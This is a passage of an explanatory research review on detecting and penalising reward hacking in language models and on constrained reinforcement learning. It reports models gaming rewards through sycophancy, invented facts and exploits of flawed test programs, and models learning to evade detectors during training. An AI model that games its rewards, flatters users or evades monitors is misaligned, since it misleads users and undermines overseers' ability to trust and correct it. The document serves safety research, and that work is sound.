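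Wong and colleagues tested these ideas on two other tasks. In the first, the model answered medical questions to which they had added a suggested diagnosis that was right half the time. An answer earned 1.0 for matching a physician's reply and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion, so a model that always agreed could average about 0.75. The untrained model matched the physician on about a quarter of the questions. The hack in this task was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In the second task, the model wrote short biographies for a reward that gave double weight to the number of facts, and it learned to invent facts.

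For both tasks, the researchers used easier training examples and made the detectors flag more answers. They also used a more capable judge where that helped, and used the probes for screening. On the medical questions, sycophantic answers fell by 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. Accuracy barely changed. On the biographies, the improved judge reduced the hacking rate by 86 percentage points.

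The improved probe for biographies reduced it by only 9. In tests, the probe had flagged 68 percent of invented biographies and 32 percent of honest ones. But it flagged only about 30 percent of the invented biographies that the model wrote as hacking took hold. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same during training, the probe flagged honest biographies about as often as invented ones, and no penalty based on it could have worked.

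### Detectors that kept working

Some detectors keep working throughout long training. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained the model GPT-OSS-20B on coding problems with three known flaws in the testing program. The set-up comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The instructions described the flaws and prohibited exploiting them, but under ordinary training the model still learned to exploit them often.

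Ustaomeroglu and Qu built their detector before the model learned to hack. They had another language model write examples of hacking and of honest work, fed these to the original model, and trained the detector on the resulting activations. In a test on 553 answers from a model that had since learned to hack, the detector flagged every hacked answer and raised 14 false alarms, ten of them on answers whose reasoning contained passages about hacking.

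They then used the detector in fresh training runs. Flagged words lost reward, and heavily flagged answers also lost the reward for passing the tests. Losing that reward amounts to a penalty of R, and the penalties on individual words add to it. If the detector misses almost nothing, the total can therefore exceed the break-even penalty even when q is 0. Hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs, and the models solved more new problems honestly than models trained without the detector. A much simpler linear probe did about as well, so the success doesn't seem to depend on their detector.

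How the detector is used in training also matters. In other runs, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model to lower the detector's score directly rather than through the reward. By step 720, the detector no longer flagged known examples of hacking.

Most of the detectors that worked were trained on examples of the hack they were meant to catch, but such training doesn't guarantee that a detector will keep working. Jiang and colleagues trained a detector based on word frequencies on the same data as HackTrace. At first it rated a cheating answer as more suspicious than an honest one 96 percent of the time. By step 240 this had fallen to 14 percent, and 46 percent of the passing answers in training were cheating. When HackTrace was later applied to the same answers, it caught nearly all the cheating ones.

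The models in these experiments have between 4 and 20 billion parameters. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, so detection rates from small models may not hold for the largest ones.

### Wider misbehaviour and current practice

An undetected hack may affect a model's behaviour beyond the task where it occurred. Wong and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic, for the finding that models that learn to hack can become misaligned more generally. According to *Steering RL Training*, Anthropic's researchers found that penalising hacks with perfectly accurate labels limited this broader misalignment in a large model. A fallible detector would presumably limit it less, since any hack it misses can still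 reinforce cheating.

Inoculation prompting has also had success. The designer tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, then removes this instruction afterwards. The aim is to stop the model from treating the hack as permission to misbehave in other ways. The method is much less reliable at stopping the hacking itself. In *Steering RL Training*, it gave modest protection on average, but some models still hacked almost all the time once the instruction was removed.

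NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers of the largest models describe efforts to detect and prevent reward hacking while training models on coding tasks, and to measure and reduce it in the models they release. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic describes how it trained a model of its large Opus class on many of its real training tasks that could be hacked. It considers the resulting model a plausible example of what its normal training might produce without significant work to prevent and detect hacking. Anthropic says that even with that work, the industry has no general solution to reward hacking.

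## What must a designer specify for a constraint instead of a penalty?

For a constraint, the designer specifies how often the agent may enter a bad state, and the training algorithm finds a penalty that keeps the agent within that limit. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for testing such algorithms, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. The designer can instead set an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm raise the fine until the car meets it.

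### Reward, cost and level

A designer who uses a CMDP can leave the reward unchanged, including its flaws, but has to choose a cost function and a constraint level. The level usually limits a discounted sum of costs, but *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, also mentions limits on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some amount and on the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes. The choice matters when rare disasters are worse than frequent small lapses. A limit of one step in lava per episode, on average, permits both a robot that takes one such step in every episode and a robot that spends 100 steps in lava in one episode out of 100. Only the second robot would break a rule that at most 0.5 percent of episodes may contain more than ten steps in lava.

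Safety Gym supplies cost functions but no limits on them, because Ray and colleagues leave that choice to the designer. The designer should expect the agent to go all the way to the limit whenever the bad state earns extra reward. For example, if the limit allows such hacking in 5 percent of episodes, an optimal agent will hack in about 5 percent of them.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train an agent under a constraint is the Lagrangian method, which *SGPC* (2026) still describes as a typical approach. It gives the cost a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and combines reward and cost into one quantity:

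L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d),

where J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected total cost and d the constraint level. For any fixed λ, the policy with the highest L is the one that would be optimal under a penalty of λ per unit of cost, because the term λd is the same for every policy.

The method looks for the policy with the highest L when λ takes whatever value makes L lowest. If a policy costs more than d, raising λ lowers its L without limit. If it costs less than d, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the ordinary return. The winner is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return. An algorithm approaches it by repeating three steps:

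1. Train the policy for a while on the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Measure the average cost of the current policy.
3. Add η × (J_C − d) to λ, where η is a small step size, and set λ to 0 if the result is negative.

In the toy task, each lap has a cost of 1 and the level is 0. The discount factor is 0.95 and η is 0.01. Suppose the agent finds the optimal policy in every round of training.

| Round | λ | Optimal policy | Cost | Change in λ |
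|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Circle for ever | 20 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Circle for ever | 20 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | Circle for ever | 20 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Finish at once | 0 | 0 |

The multiplier stops at 0.6 without anyone having to calculate it, just above the penalty of 0.5 that the earlier calculation required. If a lap earned 5 instead of 1, the multiplier would need 23 updates to pass the new threshold of 4.5. With the original reward and a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever would have a total cost of 100, and a single update would raise the multiplier to 1, above the threshold of 0.9.

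A level above zero can make the multiplier swing. With d = 1, it rises by 0.19 after a round of circling and falls by 0.01 after a round of finishing, so the agent ends up circling for ever in one round out of 20. Its average cost over the rounds is exactly 1, but each policy has a cost of either 20 or 0. Real agents change more gradually but have the same problem. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the multiplier tends to oscillate and overshoot, so agents break the constraint during training. They dampen the swings by adding two terms to the update, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast the cost is changing. Oscillation remains common in methods that learn from stored experience, according to *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*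 (2026).

The designer also has to choose the step size η. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that results depend heavily on it. A badly chosen step size can make training slow or unstable, but unlike a badly chosen penalty, it doesn't change which policy the designer has asked for.

### RCPO and CPO

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced RCPO, a version of the Lagrangian method for agents with a critic. A critic is a network that learns to predict future reward, which makes training more efficient. It relies on rewards that add up step by step, so it can't directly learn a limit on, say, the average over an episode. RCPO therefore trains the policy and the critic on the reward minus λ times the cost of each step, but updates λ using the quantity that the designer limited. The critic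 learns fastest and λ changes slowest, so that the policy has time to adapt to each value of λ.

Tessler and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, RCPO converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint. The most important assumption is that an agent trained only to reduce the per-step cost would always end up within the limit. This is plausible for a robot that must not strain its motors, since it can always stop using them. The assumption fails if the agent can get stuck breaking the limit because no small change to its behaviour reduces the cost.

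*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method, CPO, that estimates at each update how small changes to the policy would affect return and cost, without carrying over a multiplier from the previous update. CPO then picks the change with the best predicted return among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. If no such change exists, it ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost. The aim is for every policy during training, including the early ones, to stay near the limit.

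Achiam and colleagues proved that, before the approximations needed in practice, an update can exceed the level by at most

√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ limits how far the policy can move in one update and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose the next action. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,400 times ε, so the guarantee by itself is weak. CPO stayed much closer to its limits than this in their experiments, and closer than the Lagrangian method did.

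Later tests reversed that ranking. Across 18 Safety Gym tasks, Ray and colleagues found that CPO agents went over their limit by 59 percent as much as agents trained without constraints, compared with 2 to 3 percent as much for two Lagrangian methods. CPO kept 78 percent of the unconstrained agents' return, while the Lagrangian methods kept 24 and 33 percent. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, also found that CPO-type methods earned higher rewards and Lagrangian methods were safer. Some of CPO's extra return presumably came from driving through obstacles, so it doesn't count in CPO's favour if the limit was a real requirement.

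### The exchange rate

With a constraint, the designer doesn't have to decide how much reward would make up for a bad state. Ray and colleagues argue that a designer can't work out before training which penalty weight corresponds to a given safety requirement. Simple tasks with a formula for the weight are exceptions, but experiments on larger tasks support their claim.

Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots to move while using at most 25 percent of their motors' torque on average. They compared RCPO with several fixed penalty weights. The table shows one of these weights, 0.1.

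| Robot | Torque, fixed weight | Reward, fixed weight | Torque, RCPO | Reward, RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8% | 16.5 | 24.0% | 72.7 |
| Walker | 13.6% | 823.5 | 25.2% | 591.6 |
| Hopper | 15.7% | 865.9 | 26.0% | 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.5% | 1,151.8 | 24.3% | 606.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 13.9% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6% | 1,012.2 | 15.2% | 1,031.5 |

The same weight left two robots over the limit and stopped the half-cheetah from earning any reward. With RCPO, every robot ended below the limit or within 2 percentage points of it, without anyone choosing a weight for each one. The returns were not always good, however. A walker trained with no penalty was already within the limit, using 24.6 percent torque, and it earned 3,364, far more than with RCPO.

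A penalty weight may not carry over to another implementation of the same task. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an attempt to reproduce the half-cheetah result. In the new code, a weight of 1.0, ten times the original, had a much weaker effect, giving an average torque of 39 percent and a reward of about 1,500. The limit on torque meant the same thing in both versions, though the multiplier needed a larger step size in the new one.

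Other researchers report similar differences. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle but had to stay inside a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, it violated this constraint heavily, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search for the fixed weight that best reduced violations without clearly lowering the return. The chosen weights ranged from 0.3 to 10 across five environments, and in one environment no tested weight met this standard.

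Some constrained methods still require the designer to set an exchange rate between reward and cost. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey) multiplies a function of the excess cost by a fixed factor. Its theorem requires this factor to be at least as large as the multiplier for the best feasible policy, a value the designer rarely knows before training.

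### What the designer still has to know

A constraint limits only the behaviour that its cost function measures. If the designer of the toy task forbids laps of the first loop but overlooks the second, the agent switches to the second loop, just as it does under a penalty. The measured cost is then 0, so the multiplier does not rise.

Ray and colleagues discuss a general version of this objection, that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost function. They reply that a designer can learn cost functions from human data, just as with rewards, and that prohibitions may carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. Some rules against reward hacking also carry over, such as a rule against overwriting tests, which applies to every coding task. But many hacks depend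 on the details of one environment, such as the sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered, and a rule against them has little use elsewhere.

The designer also needs a level that some policy can meet. Otherwise the measured cost never falls to the level and the multiplier keeps growing. Roy and colleagues showed this by training a simulated character that was never allowed to touch the ground. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced this impossible rule with a feasible one. By then the multiplier was so large that each update changed the policy drastically, and the agent's performance collapsed.

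To keep learning stable, they scale the weights on the constraints and the main reward so that the weights always add up to 1. An unmet constraint can still dominate training, but the updates stay bounded. The agent still can't meet an impossible constraint, so the designer has to notice that it isn't being met.

### Levels as frequencies

A designer may know that a robot should avoid lava without knowing what total cost to allow. Roy and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which researchers first trained an agent without constraints to learn what range of costs to expect. Their own method avoids this step by using only indicator costs, which are 1 when the agent shows some behaviour and 0 when it doesn't.

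The expected discounted cost is then the frequency of the behaviour multiplied by the sum of the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² and so on. In a long episode this sum is close to 1/(1 − γ). A limit of 1 percent of steps therefore corresponds to a discounted level of 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and 1 when γ is 0.99, but the designer can state it as 1 percent in both cases. Roy and colleagues skip the discounting and compare the limit with the share of recent steps on which the agent showed the behaviour.

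They tested the idea on characters for video games. In the smaller of two environments, the character had to reach a goal while meeting up to five other requirements:

| Behaviour | Limit |
|---|---|
| Looking away from a marker | 10% of steps |
| Being off the ground | 40% of steps |
| Standing in lava | 1% of steps |
| Moving above the speed limit | 1% of steps |
| Having too little energy | 1% of steps |

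They first tried to meet some of these requirements with penalties. For each requirement they tested seven weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent on every combination. When the only requirement was to look at the marker, the agents met it at all seven weights, and many also reached the goal. Adding the lava requirement gave 49 combinations, of which two produced an agent that met both requirements and did its task well. One had weights of 0.1 for the marker and 2 for lava, and the other had 0.25 and 1. When they added the energy requirement, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that met all three requirements and did its task well.

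Lava made the search harder because it was often in the character's way, and a third requirement narrowed the choice further. A finer grid might have contained a good combination of weights, but each added requirement multiplies the number of runs by the number of weights tested.

When any one of the five constraints was applied alone, the agent met the limit and still learned to reach the goal. When all five applied together, it met them all but failed at the task. It had settled on a trivial behaviour that satisfied every limit, and it could hardly change that behaviour without breaking one of them. The scaled weights made this worse, because the constraints left almost no weight for the main reward while the agent was searching for a feasible policy.

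Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a success constraint, which required the agent to reach the goal in at least 99 percent of episodes. The agent learned to do so while meeting the other five limits. Training was even faster when they gave the main reward the same weight as the success constraint. The success signal appears only when the agent reaches the goal, whereas the main reward also includes small amounts for getting closer.

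The method also worked in a much larger world with buildings, mountains and jump-pads, where the agent had to reach its goal in 80 percent of episodes and stay within four behavioural limits. Training took up to 50 million steps. The step size for the multipliers was 0.00005, compared with 0.03 in the smaller environment, so the method still required some tuning.

The comparison with penalties is not quite even, because each run in the grid search lasted 3 million steps, while the runs with five constraints lasted 10 million. Longer training might have helped some of the penalised agents. But the 343 grid-search runs took about a billion steps in total and covered only three requirements.

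A success constraint also needs a measure of success that the agent can't hack. A program can easily check whether a character has reached a goal. But in a coding task where the hack is to overwrite the tests, requiring 99 percent of answers to pass would push the model towards the hack. The designer would have to measure success another way, perhaps with hidden tests.

### Capping the share of flagged answers

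In these simulated tasks, the program always had a correct record of whether the agent was standing in lava. For a language model, a designer usually has to rely on a detector that makes mistakes. The natural constraint is then a cap on the share of answers that the detector flags.

Suppose that the detector flags 90 percent of hacks and 10 percent of honest answers, and that a share h of the model's answers are hacks. The flagged share is 0.9h + 0.1(1 − h), or 0.1 + 0.8h. If the designer caps this at 15 percent, h can be at most 0.05/0.8, or 6.25 percent. In general,

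highest hacking rate = (cap − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

The detector flags 10 percent of answers even from a model that never hacks, so honest work can't meet a cap below 10 percent. Under such a cap, the multiplier would keep rising, and the model could lower the flagged share only by giving answers that the detector flags less often than ordinary honest work. These might be empty answers or hacks that the detector misses.

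To set the cap, the designer needs to know the detector's two error rates but not the value of the hack. If the reward for passing the tests doubles, the break-even penalty also doubles, but a cap of 15 percent still allows 6.25 percent hacking. The multiplier has to rise to the larger penalty during training.

The next table applies the formula to the detectors that Wong and colleagues measured before training, with the cap set 5 percentage points above each detector's false-alarm rate.

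| Detector | Cap | Hacking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90 percent accurate | 15% | 6.3% |
| Judge, Kimi K2.5 | 10% | 6.1% |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 9% | 7.9% |
| Probe, usual threshold | 15% | 12.2% |
| Probe, lower threshold | 45% | 10.4% |

The designer can't rule out hacking by setting the cap equal to the false-alarm rate, because the measured rate varies by chance. In a batch of 256 honest answers, the flagged share would typically differ from 10 percent by about 2 percentage points. Misestimating the false-alarm rate by a few points also matters. If the true rate in the first example were 5 percent instead of 10, the 15 percent cap would allow nearly 12 percent hacking.

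The larger danger is that the detection rate falls as the model learns, as it did with several of Wong and colleagues' detectors. If it fell from 90 to 50 percent, the same cap would allow 12.5 percent of answers to be hacks. At a detection rate of 15 percent, every answer could be a hack without breaking the cap. The algorithm adjusts the multiplier using only the flagged share, so it would lower the multiplier as the model learned to avoid detection. The designer therefore needs fresh labels here too.

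An overall cap also doesn't limit where the model hacks. Hacking raises reward most on problems the model can't solve honestly. If such problems made up 6 percent of the training set, the model could hack every one of them and still meet the 15 percent cap. Separate caps for easy and hard problems would prevent this, if the designer could tell which were which.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a penalty with a constraint on a language model that had already learned to exploit its reward. They first reconstructed the reward from the model's behaviour, then used known examples of hacking to separate the part that came from suspicious features, such as padding or needless caveats. For the penalty, they subtracted a multiple of this part from the rest of the reward. For the constraint, they capped the part's average, typically at 10 to 20 percent of its original value, and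 used a multiplier to set its weight.

The penalty and constraint versions performed almost equally well. The gap between the proxy reward and the true reward fell from 1.86 to 0.41 with the penalty and to 0.45 with the constraint. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 percent to 8.2 percent with the penalty and 8.8 percent with the constraint. The constraint saved the work of tuning a penalty weight but did not produce a better model. Both versions required the same knowledge of the hack, in the form of roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples.

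### Learning constraints from demonstrations

A designer who can't list the bad states may still have examples of good behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that use demonstrations by experts to try to infer the constraints they follow. The basic approach compares the experts with an agent that only maximises the reward. If the agent would pass through a state to earn more reward and the experts consistently avoid it, the state is probably off limits.

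In the toy task, an expert who always finishes at once gives up the higher return from circling. If the expert is trying to maximise the given reward, the obvious explanation is that circling is forbidden. Inverse reward design lacks the evidence these demonstrations provide, because it works from the proxy reward alone.

The experts don't have to know about the hack. Programmers who have never thought of overwriting a test function won't do it in their demonstrations, and the method can infer a constraint from the fact that they never do. For the same reason, the method can also rule out an honest solution that is better than anything the experts tried.

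The method in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learns only hard constraints, which the agent must never break. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) extends the approach to soft constraints, which give different actions and states different penalties. This suits experts who occasionally break a rule when keeping it would have serious drawbacks, but the method must also estimate the penalty for each violation, as well as which states to avoid.

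## Do constraints succeed where fixed penalties fail?

In some tasks, the agent has to mix two kinds of behaviour in set proportions, and no fixed penalty produces that mix. The designer can instead specify the proportions directly with a constraint. But the usual way to train an agent under a constraint is to adjust a penalty during training, which can also fail to produce the mix.

### A tolerated risk of 1 percent

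Massiani and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example in which an agent makes a single choice. The agent starts in a safe state and can either stay and receive no reward, or leave, receive a reward of 1, and fail one step later. With a discount factor of 0.1, leaving carries a discounted risk of 0.1, but the designer tolerates only 0.01. Under the best policy within this limit, the agent leaves with a probability of 0.1.

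Suppose the designer instead subtracts a penalty p when the agent fails. An agent that leaves with probability θ then has an expected return of

θ × (1 − 0.1p).

The agent does best by always leaving if the penalty p is below 10, and by never leaving if p is above 10. At exactly 10 its return is 0 whatever it does, so it is indifferent between always leaving, never leaving and leaving a tenth of the time. The formula doesn't include the tolerated risk, so a designer who tolerated a risk of 0.05 would arrive at the same penalty of 10 and the same indifferent agent.

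The best policy here has to be random. A penalty can make a random policy optimal only by making the policy's actions equally good, and then any other mixture of those actions is also optimal. For the same reason, no fixed penalty could keep the agent in the toy task at an average of one lap. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks in which the designer accepts some risk.

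### A third of the time in each region

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a slightly larger case, the monitoring problem. A robot moves between a base and two regions, R₁ and R₂. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. A robot that chooses each move by tossing a fair coin meets these requirements exactly, because it spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

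The designer can turn the requirements into a single reward by giving the robot 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. Rewarding the robot for being in a region has the same effect as penalising it for being anywhere else.

| λ₁ | λ₂ | Best behaviour | Time at base | Time in R₁ | Time in R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Alternate between base and R₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
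| 0.9 | 0.9 | Return to base every second step | 1/2 | at most 1/2 | the rest |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | Stay in R₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Anything | any | any | any |

None of the first three rows meets both requirements. In the last row the robot earns 1 per step wherever it is, so the coin-tossing policy is optimal, but so is every other policy.

The Lagrangian method adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ automatically, but at any moment it still trains the robot on one such pair of weights. When the robot neglects R₁, λ₁ rises past 1 and the robot moves to R₁. It stays there until λ₂ has risen further, then moves to R₂. Averaged over all of training, the robot spends the right amount of time in each region, but whenever the designer stops training, the resulting robot follows only one of these policies.

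Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the robot observes the multipliers and learns the best behaviour for each combination of values. When the robot is later in use, its policy stays fixed but the multipliers keep moving. In one simulation, λ₁ changed after every ten steps by

0.5 × (1/3 − share of those steps spent in R₁).

Ten steps elsewhere raise λ₁ by 0.17, and ten steps in R₁ lower it by 0.33. The multiplier thus tracks the shortfall in the robot's time in R₁, and the robot goes there once the shortfall is large enough. The robot spent too much or too little time in R₁ during every stretch of ten steps, but over 1,000 stretches it averaged a third. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that a robot run this way meets its requirements in the long run and earns close to the highest possible reward, with a smaller gap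 when the multiplier is adjusted in smaller steps. They also tested the method in a square arena with four regions, which the robot had to occupy for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the time. All 100 test runs met all four requirements.

The robot has already learned what to do at each value of the multipliers, so it can switch behaviour at once, whereas under the ordinary Lagrangian method it has to relearn. In one run, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the robot's behaviour changed only after about 390,000.

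This remedy requires measuring the constrained behaviour for as long as the agent is in use. A robot can easily track its own position, but a language model limited to reward hacking in at most 5 percent of its answers would need a detector to check every answer. The model might also do all its hacking in one stretch, since the constraint limits only the long-run average.

### Fixed penalties with memory

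If the multipliers work as a memory, a designer can also add a memory to the state and keep the penalty fixed. In the toy task, suppose the state includes the number of laps so far, and every lap after the first has a penalty of 0.6. Finishing at once returns 10, one lap followed by finishing returns 10.5, two laps return 10.4, and circling forever returns 8.6, so the agent makes exactly one lap and then finishes. It has the same return and cost as the best random policy under a limit of one lap, and this time no other policy is equally good.

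Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, develop this idea. Their agent observes the cost it has accumulated so far. If an episode's total cost goes over a limit c, the agent loses λ times that total. They proved that the share of episodes over the limit stays at or below α if

λ ≥ (V_free − V_safe) / (α × c),

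where V_free is the best return without any limit and V_safe the best return when no episode may exceed it. Suppose these are 20 and 10, the limit is 10 and the designer accepts violations in 5 percent of episodes. The formula gives a λ of 20, so an episode with a cost of 11 loses 220. The agent has far more to lose than to gain by exceeding the limit, and may do so much less often than the designer would have allowed. The theorem guarantees that the agent meets the requirement, but it may give up reward unnecessarily. The designer also can't know V_free and V_safe before training. In practice, Jiang, Mai and colleagues multiply λ by 0.95 whenever the agent's recent episodes have all stayed within the limit, so their penalty moves after all.

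A newer method keeps the reward truly fixed. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) add to the state a running total z of how far the agent has exceeded its limit. On each step that takes z to z′, the agent receives an extra reward of

Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where Φ is 0 while the agent is within its limit, rises slowly at first and then at a constant rate. This resembles potential-based shaping, except that the last potential doesn't vanish from the sum. The extra rewards add up to −Φ of the final total, so an agent that ends with a large violation has a lower return. For tasks with a finite number of states and actions, they proved that both the lost reward and the total violation grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Over 100 times as many steps, the total violation grows about tenfold, so the average per step falls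 to a tenth.

The claim that no fixed weights solve the monitoring problem is therefore true only for rewards that ignore the past. A robot that remembers where it has been can solve the problem without choosing at random, by repeating the cycle base, R₁, R₁, base, R₂, R₂.

### The cosine example

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against fixed penalties in deep learning more generally. Its main example is to find the x between 0 and π/2 that minimises cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is π/6. The designer could instead minimise cos x + c × sin x for some fixed weight c.

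| x | cos x | sin x | Total, c = 0.5 | Total, c = 1 | Total, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π/6 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.37 | 1.87 |
| π/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

With any weight below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. With any weight above 1, it is at 0, which stays further inside the limit than necessary and has the worst possible cosine. The total is concave between 0 and π/2, so no weight puts the minimum at π/6. This is worse than in the monitoring problem, where the right policy was at least tied for best at one pair of weights.

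The example assumes that the designer must choose a single x. If the limit applied only to the average, the designer could choose 0 and π/2 half the time each. The average sine would then be 0.5, as required, and the average cosine would also be 0.5, much better than the 0.87 at π/6. At a weight of 1 this mixture is tied for best, just like the coin-tossing policy. Reinforcement learning agents can usually randomise, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite a proof that in a CMDP the best feasible policy is always optimal for some set of weights. The cosine example applies more directly to a system with only one final form, such as a network that has to fit into a phone's memory. A neural network policy falls between these two cases, because it can choose actions at random but can't necessarily reproduce every mixture of two policies.

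### Seven training runs or one

Even when a suitable weight exists, the designer has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a neural network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero, and searched for a penalty weight that would achieve this. The first two runs left 25 and 85 percent of the parameters in use. Five more runs, each with a weight between the best two so far, brought the network to within 1 percentage point of the target. The Lagrangian method can solve the same problem in a single run, which took 1.6 percent longer than a run with a fixed penalty.

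In a second test, Ramirez and colleagues required a classifier's average predicted probability for one of two classes to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 percent, and the other six raised it to 75 percent or more. The researchers then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for updating the multiplier, and 15 of them brought the average to within one percentage point of 70 percent. The classifier was then right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the penalty that came closest to the target.

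Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might find a good weight between 1 and 2.15, the range in which the average jumps past the target. The experiment therefore shows how narrow the range of good weights can be, but doesn't prove that there are none. Only the five smallest step sizes failed, because the multiplier rose too slowly to reach the right value before training ended. A designer can recognise this problem because the multiplier is still rising when training ends. There is no comparable sign of an unsuitable penalty weight unless the designer compares the result with a stated target.

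### A level that others can check

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make designers more accountable. A constraint level is a claim about the finished system that other people can test or object to, and everyone can see when the designer relaxes it. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much, but it can pass for routine tuning. For example, a company that wants a language model to give no unsafe answers may lower the penalty and accept a few in exchange for slightly more helpful answers overall, without ever stating that trade.

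This is a good reason to state a level, but a designer can also state a level for an agent trained with a fixed penalty and test the agent against it before release. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, so an agent trained with a constraint needs the same test.

A constraint can also guarantee less than its stated limit suggests. *Leash* (2025), a method for shortening language models' answers, starts from the requirement that no answer exceed a target length. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this for every answer, so the method limits the average length instead. This substitution is more serious when the constraint is meant to prevent disasters, because Oh, Nguyen and colleagues warn in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a limit on the average still permits a rare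 catastrophe.

### When the designer tolerates no failures

If the tolerated risk in the bounded-risk example is zero instead, the right policy is never to leave the safe state, and any penalty above 10 makes this the only optimal policy. The designer then no longer has to find one exact penalty and, at least in theory, can safely set it higher than necessary.

Massiani and colleagues explain why this holds generally under the assumptions of their p* theorem. A rule against any failure applies to each run individually, so the designer could enforce it by deleting every action that leaves the viability kernel. The result is an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic optimal policy. A large enough penalty has the same effect as deleting those actions, because the agent never takes them. The designer can't enforce a limit above zero this way, because each of those actions is acceptable as long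 as the agent takes it rarely.

Designers usually want no reward hacking at all, so penalties can work for most hacks. An imperfect detector makes this goal harder to reach with constraints than with penalties. With the 90 percent accurate detector described earlier, a 15 percent cap on flagged answers still permits some hacking, but under a suitable penalty an optimal model wouldn't hack at all, because honest work would be its best choice.

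### When the multiplier doesn't settle

With a step size of zero, the Lagrangian method is the same as a fixed penalty. Otherwise, it repeatedly solves penalised tasks whose weight keeps changing, so it has some of the same problems. Ramirez and colleagues' own example shows this. At the correct multiplier for a limit of 0.5, about 0.58, the total cos x + 0.58 sin x peaks at the right answer, π/6. A method that moves downhill therefore moves away from that point, and the plain Lagrangian method never settles there.

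Ramirez and colleagues solve this by damping the multiplier with a controller, which is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method. That method adds a penalty on the squared distance from the limit, here (κ/2) × (sin x − 0.5)². Once κ exceeds about 1.54, the peak at π/6 becomes a valley. With enough damping, their method found the right answer at every limit they tried, but the designer must also choose how much damping to use.

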